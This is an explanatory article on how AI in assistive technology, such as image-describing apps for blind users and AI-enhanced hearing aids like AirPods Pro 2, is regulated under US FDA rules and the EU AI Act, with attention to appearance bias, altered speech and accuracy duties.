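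Image generators show what such a standard can look like. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), researchers generated 5,984 images from prompts about beautiful and ugly features. Lighter-skinned people appeared in 86.5% of the images, and raters judged 74% to show younger people. This is only indirect evidence about Be My AI, because making a picture is a different task from describing one. But both kinds of model learn from images and text on the internet, so a model that describes images could well have picked up similar preferences.

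Costabel can't dismiss an odd remark about her jaw by looking in a mirror or at the faces around her, as a sighted person could, so she has to weigh it against what other people tell her. A 20-year-old blind man she interviewed used AI to choose photos for a dating profile, and its descriptions of his hair color and expressions didn't match his own understanding of them. He said this could make a person feel insecure. Helena Lewis-Smith, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, warned that blind people may now compare themselves with an AI's version of their perfect self. These individual accounts and one expert's concern don't establish how often such comments cause lasting harm.

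Compliments from these assistants are no more reliable. Redmond jokingly asked Be My AI whether he was "a fine specimen of a man", and it agreed that he looked well-presented and had a pleasant demeanor, but his leading question may have prompted the compliment.

Banning all comments on appearance would let down the people who ask for them. The head of Envision, which makes a similar app, said that customers' first question is often how they look. One of Xie and colleagues' participants used Be My AI to check the color, placement and balance of her makeup, while another trusted only a sighted person for feedback on her outfits. If the app says "the blush is darker on your left cheek," the user can fix it. If she also wants an opinion, she could set the standard herself, for example by asking whether the makeup would suit a job interview.

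## What the law requires of devices that alter perception

The US rules for over-the-counter hearing aids set numerical limits on properties such as loudness, distortion and delay, but none on changes to words. A hearing aid can therefore meet every limit and still turn a waiter's "fifteen" into "fifty". Under European law, it does matter whether AI has changed the meaning of speech, but mainly for deciding when a company must mark its output as AI-generated.

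The rules for a device depend partly on what its maker claims about it. *Over-the-counter hearing aid controls*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), defines a hearing aid as any wearable device that its maker designs, offers or represents as an aid for impaired hearing. Headphones that a company sells to anyone who eats in noisy restaurants may fall outside this definition, even if they process sound the same way.

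### Limits on loudness, distortion and delay

In 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, issued its rule on over-the-counter hearing aids, which adults who believe they have mild to moderate hearing loss can buy without seeing a professional. The final rule capped sound output at lower levels than the FDA had first proposed, but left the other performance requirements largely unchanged (Federal Register, 2022).

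The table compares the main limits with Apple's results for its AirPods Pro 2 earbuds. The results come from the FDA's decision summary, which the consulting firm Innolitics has republished as *Hearing Aid Feature (HAF)*.

| Property | Limit | AirPods Pro 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum output | 111 dB, or 117 dB if the device automatically amplifies loud sounds less | 105.93 dB |
| Distortion and noise | 5% | 1% or less |
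| Noise from the device itself | 32 dBA (decibels weighted for human hearing) | 28.2 dBA |
| Delay | 15 ms | 3.15 ms |
| Bandwidth | At least 250 to 5,000 Hz | 100 to 10,000 Hz |

To measure distortion, a tester plays a pure tone and checks how much of the output lies at other frequencies:

distortion = √(power at other frequencies / total power)

At the 5% limit, the unwanted part has 0.25% of the total power, or 26 dB below the total. This test can detect a buzzing loudspeaker, but it can't detect a device that changes a spoken number, because the test signal contains no words.

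Some systems, including the speech enhancer L3-SE and the University of Washington's conversation assistant, are currently too slow to meet the delay limit for over-the-counter hearing aids. A slower device may still be legal, because eCFR's *Prescription hearing aid labeling* classifies any hearing aid that doesn't meet the over-the-counter requirements as a prescription device.

One provision requires testers to switch off features such as automatic muting when they measure the device's own noise, because these features would make the device seem quieter than it is. The rule has no equivalent test for a network that mutes an alarm.

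An over-the-counter hearing aid must have a volume control and let users adjust the device to their needs, but it doesn't need a setting that bypasses its processing. Its instructions must explain the controls, list the technical measurements and summarize any performance studies the maker has run. The maker doesn't have to test or disclose how often the device suppresses a voice or a warning sound. Users can still sue under product liability, contract and consumer protection law.

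### What Apple had to show

In September 2024, the FDA authorized software that turns AirPods Pro 2 into a hearing aid. It uses an audiogram, a chart of the quietest sounds a person can hear at different frequencies, to calculate how much to amplify each frequency. The wearer can then adjust the amplification, tone and left-right balance.

Apple tested the software on 118 adults at three sites for about a month. Half used the automatic settings, which they could adjust themselves, and an audiologist set up the AirPods for the other half. The main outcome was a seven-item questionnaire on topics such as daily use, satisfaction and quality of life, with each item scored from 1 to 5.

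The self-fitting group averaged 25.5 points out of 35 and the other group 26.6. Before the trial, Apple had set 3 points as the largest acceptable shortfall. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 2.39, so the software passed. However, the self-fitting group scored about 1.5 points higher than the other group at the largest site and about 3 points lower, equal to the permitted shortfall, at the other two. The FDA could not explain the variation but did not consider it clinically significant.

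The two groups performed similarly on QuickSIN, a test in which participants repeated speech heard against background noise. This was the trial's closest measure of faithfulness, because it compared what people heard with what the talker said. But it tested only speech that participants were trying to follow, so it can't show whether they would have noticed a waiter behind them. The trial recorded no harmful events related to the software, but a participant who missed a bicycle bell and wasn't hurt would have had nothing to report.

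AirPods also have features that select sounds. Apple's *Using AirPods Pro 2 with iPhone and iPad* (2024) describes one, Conversation Boost, which focuses on a person in front of the wearer and can run alongside the hearing aid software. The FDA examined other audio functions mainly for their effect on the hearing aid function and judged their risks minimal. The trial therefore supports Apple's method of setting amplification but provides little evidence about what Conversation Boost removes.

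The authorization letter, FDA (2024), lists three kinds of risk for this type of software: output that is too loud, amplification that is too weak, and missed, delayed or incorrect medical treatment. It doesn't list the removal of an important sound or a change in someone's words. Makers must still document how they would handle failures in signal processing, so a careful company could include these errors in its analysis.

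### Updating software that people already use

A device's maker must notify the FDA again before releasing an update that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that makes a major change to the device's intended use. It can avoid a new submission for some updates if the FDA has approved a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, their risks and the tests that each new version must pass.

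Apple's plan covers a higher maximum amplification, a wider frequency range and new programs for particular environments. For example, Apple could release a restaurant program that amplifies low-pitched sounds less, provided the change stays within the approved limits and Apple runs the planned tests first.

A program that suppressed everyone except the person in front would be a bigger change, and Apple might need a new submission. But the plan allows environment programs with different gain settings, and a mask is also a set of gains, although it changes many times a second. Whether the plan covers such a program would depend on the plan's exact limits, which the FDA's summary leaves out.

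Users must be able to find out about changes made under the plan. The FDA requires a version history and an explanation of how the maker will inform users. Apple informs them by publishing new instructions on its website and in its Health app.

These special requirements apply to hearing aid software for separate products such as earbuds. They don't cover the network in a conventional hearing aid such as the Audéo Sphere, because other regulations classify that software together with the device.

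### Is a missed alarm an incident?

US manufacturers must report when they learn that one of their devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The reporting rule has no separate category for missed sounds.

If a hearing aid removes the sound of a smoke alarm and the wearer is badly burned, the maker would probably have to report the injury once it learned of the connection. Missing a question at dinner is not a reportable injury. The case is harder if the wearer doesn't hear the alarm but smells smoke and escapes unharmed. A malfunction is broadly a failure to perform as intended, and the maker could argue that a network trained to suppress everything except speech worked as intended. The better argument is that a hearing aid should not hide a smoke alarm, but the maker is the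 first to decide whether to report.

The instructions for over-the-counter hearing aids must tell users how to report harmful events to the FDA. This helps only when the wearer realizes that the device contributed to the harm.

### Measuring sound at the eardrum

Clinicians check hearing aids with real-ear measurement. They place a thin microphone tube near the eardrum, insert the hearing aid and play a standard signal, usually speech or a speech-like sound, from a loudspeaker. They then compare the level at each frequency with a target calculated from the person's audiogram. Apple's trial used NAL-NL2, a common formula for these targets, and took measurements at 50, 65 and 80 dB.

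If the target around 2,000 Hz is 67 dB but the clinician measures 62 dB, they can raise the amplification there by 5 dB and measure again. This measurement is good evidence that speech is loud enough for that person, because it includes the effects of the ear canal's shape and a loose ear tip.

Even these results can be hard to interpret. In Apple's trial, the FDA's table of amplification at 65 dB has higher figures for the self-fitting group at all eight frequencies, but according to the accompanying text, that group preferred slightly less amplification. The table may instead give the distance from the target, which would explain the contradiction.

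Real-ear measurement has a more basic limitation when a neural network reacts to its surroundings. If the test signal is one clear voice, the network has little to remove, so the result can't show what it would do to a second voice or an alarm. If the clinician turns noise reduction off to get a steady reading, the result describes a setting the wearer may rarely use in a restaurant. The measurement also averages sound levels over time, so a device that replaced "fifteen" with "fifty" could still match the target at every frequency.

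A better test could keep the microphone in the ear but play a realistic scene, with a friend in front, a waiter behind and an occasional alarm. To measure how much of each sound reaches the eardrum, testers could use a laboratory method in which they play the scene twice and invert one sound the second time. This works only if the device processes both versions in almost the same way. A speech generator that starts from random noise would not do this, so testers would need to compare the words or phonemes instead.

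The test would also need many repetitions. If a hearing aid let through 60 alarms out of 60, testers could be about 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 5% of similar alarms. They would also need to check whether people notice the sounds, as Starkey's researchers did with speech from behind. Hanegan and colleagues propose ending tests of new models with trials in everyday life, which could reveal sounds that a laboratory scene leaves out. The over-the-counter rule requires none of these tests.

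### Hearing aids under two European laws

European Union medical device law generally places hearing aids in a class that requires an independent body to assess the maker's evidence. The device must be safe and perform as the maker intends. A maker that promises clearer speech needs evidence for that claim, but it may not need to show that the wearer can still hear other sounds.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for high-risk systems. Under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device itself or a safety component of one, and the device requires third-party assessment. Hearing aid software that a company sells for use with earbuds fits this description well. A noise-reduction network inside a hearing aid is a less clear case, because its maker might argue that it is only one component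 and that safety doesn't depend on it.

The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them when it amended the Act in July. The duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

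The medical technology industry had wanted to meet the AI requirements through medical device law alone. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe complains that industrial AI won an exemption but medical devices did not. A single process would spare makers some duplicate paperwork. But the AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and its maker to declare that level in the instructions. Depending on the measure, wearers could learn more about faithfulness from this declaration than from what current hearing aid rules require. A maker that reported only the improvement in signal-to-noise ratio could still leave out missed alarms.

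### Does regenerated speech need a mark?

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, to mark generated or manipulated audio, images, video and text. The mark, such as a watermark, must be machine-readable, and people must have a way to detect it. The duty began on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

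The transparency duty appears to cover regenerated speech even if only one person hears it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the duty to new audio and to existing recordings that AI has altered. They exclude content that people are not meant to perceive or act on, but a diner who asks a waiter whether a dish contains nuts is meant to act on the answer.

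Live sound may qualify for a separate exemption if the user hears it immediately, nobody records or shares it, marking it is technically infeasible, and the user knows it is AI-generated. A hearing aid could meet the last condition by playing a short message when it starts regenerating speech, which would help the wearer more than a watermark she can't hear. A phone app that saved the regenerated call would not qualify.

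The first of two other relevant exceptions covers AI that performs "an assistive function for standard editing". The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution, for example by correcting grammar or improving quality. "Assistive" here doesn't mean assistance for disabled people, so a podcast editor who removes a hum could rely on the exception more easily than a hearing aid maker could.

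The second exception is for systems that don't substantially alter "the input data provided by the deployer" or its meaning. A deployer is someone who uses AI under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Read literally, the exception might not cover a device that alters a waiter's voice for a woman at dinner, because she is not a deployer and did not provide the voice. The Commission's examples suggest a broader reading, since they include transcripts of conversations and technology that helps disabled people communicate.

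Suppose the waiter says, "The soup costs fifteen dollars," and an ordinary hearing aid turns down the clatter of plates so that the woman hears the sentence more clearly. This should be exempt, because the exceptions listed in the guidelines include noise reduction that leaves the meaning unchanged. If a generative enhancer instead produces "The soup costs fifty dollars" in the waiter's voice, the exception should not apply, because the meaning has changed.

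A generator that reproduces "fifteen" correctly falls between these examples. It preserves the meaning, but the guidelines also list realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the changes that require marking. The exception should probably cover accurate regeneration, since its purpose is closer to noise reduction than to impersonation. But the same system will sometimes output "fifty" instead, and marking only the errors isn't a workable solution, because a system that could reliably detect them could correct them. A provider that can't rule out such errors would do better to mark all the output or tell users in advance that the device regenerates speech.

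For captions, the guidelines similarly exempt verbatim transcripts but require a mark on AI summaries. A caption app that shortened "The soup is fine unless you have a nut allergy" would need to mark the shorter version. But the transcript exemption assumes accuracy, and a speech recognizer such as Whisper can add a sentence that nobody said.

The EU guidelines are less consistent about omissions. A picture must be marked if removing a person from it changes its meaning, and the same duty applies to augmented reality. A headset that erased a waiter from view could therefore need a mark, while a hearing aid that erased his voice might count as reducing noise and not need one. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle these questions.

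### Vision assistants and general-purpose AI

The maker's stated purpose also matters for vision assistants. The European legal definition of a medical device includes products that compensate for a disability, and US rules have a low-risk category for electronic aids that turn images into sound or touch for people with impaired vision. A company that sells camera glasses specifically for blind people might therefore come under medical device law. A chatbot that describes photos for the general public usually would not, even if a blind person uses it to read a medicine label.

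The AI Act's transparency rules still apply to such an assistant, but they do little to protect the user from a wrong dose. Under Article 50(1), the provider must tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. Article 50(2) doesn't require short image captions or alt-text, the brief descriptions that screen readers read aloud, to be marked as AI-generated. A longer generated description may need the mark, but the mark wouldn't show whether the dose was right.

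Article 50(3) of the AI Act gives bystanders limited protection. An organization that uses AI to classify people by age or gender from biometric data must tell them it is doing so. This duty would not apply to a blind passenger who privately asks her phone about the woman opposite, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use. It could apply to a company that gave its staff glasses for classifying visitors by age.

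Consumer law addresses accuracy more directly. According to the European Commission, EU law prohibits misleading claims and omissions about a product's main characteristics. If a company advertised that its assistant read medicine labels reliably, but the assistant often got doses wrong, a regulator could challenge the advertisement. The same errors would be harder to challenge if the company promised only general descriptions and warned users not to rely on them for medical decisions.
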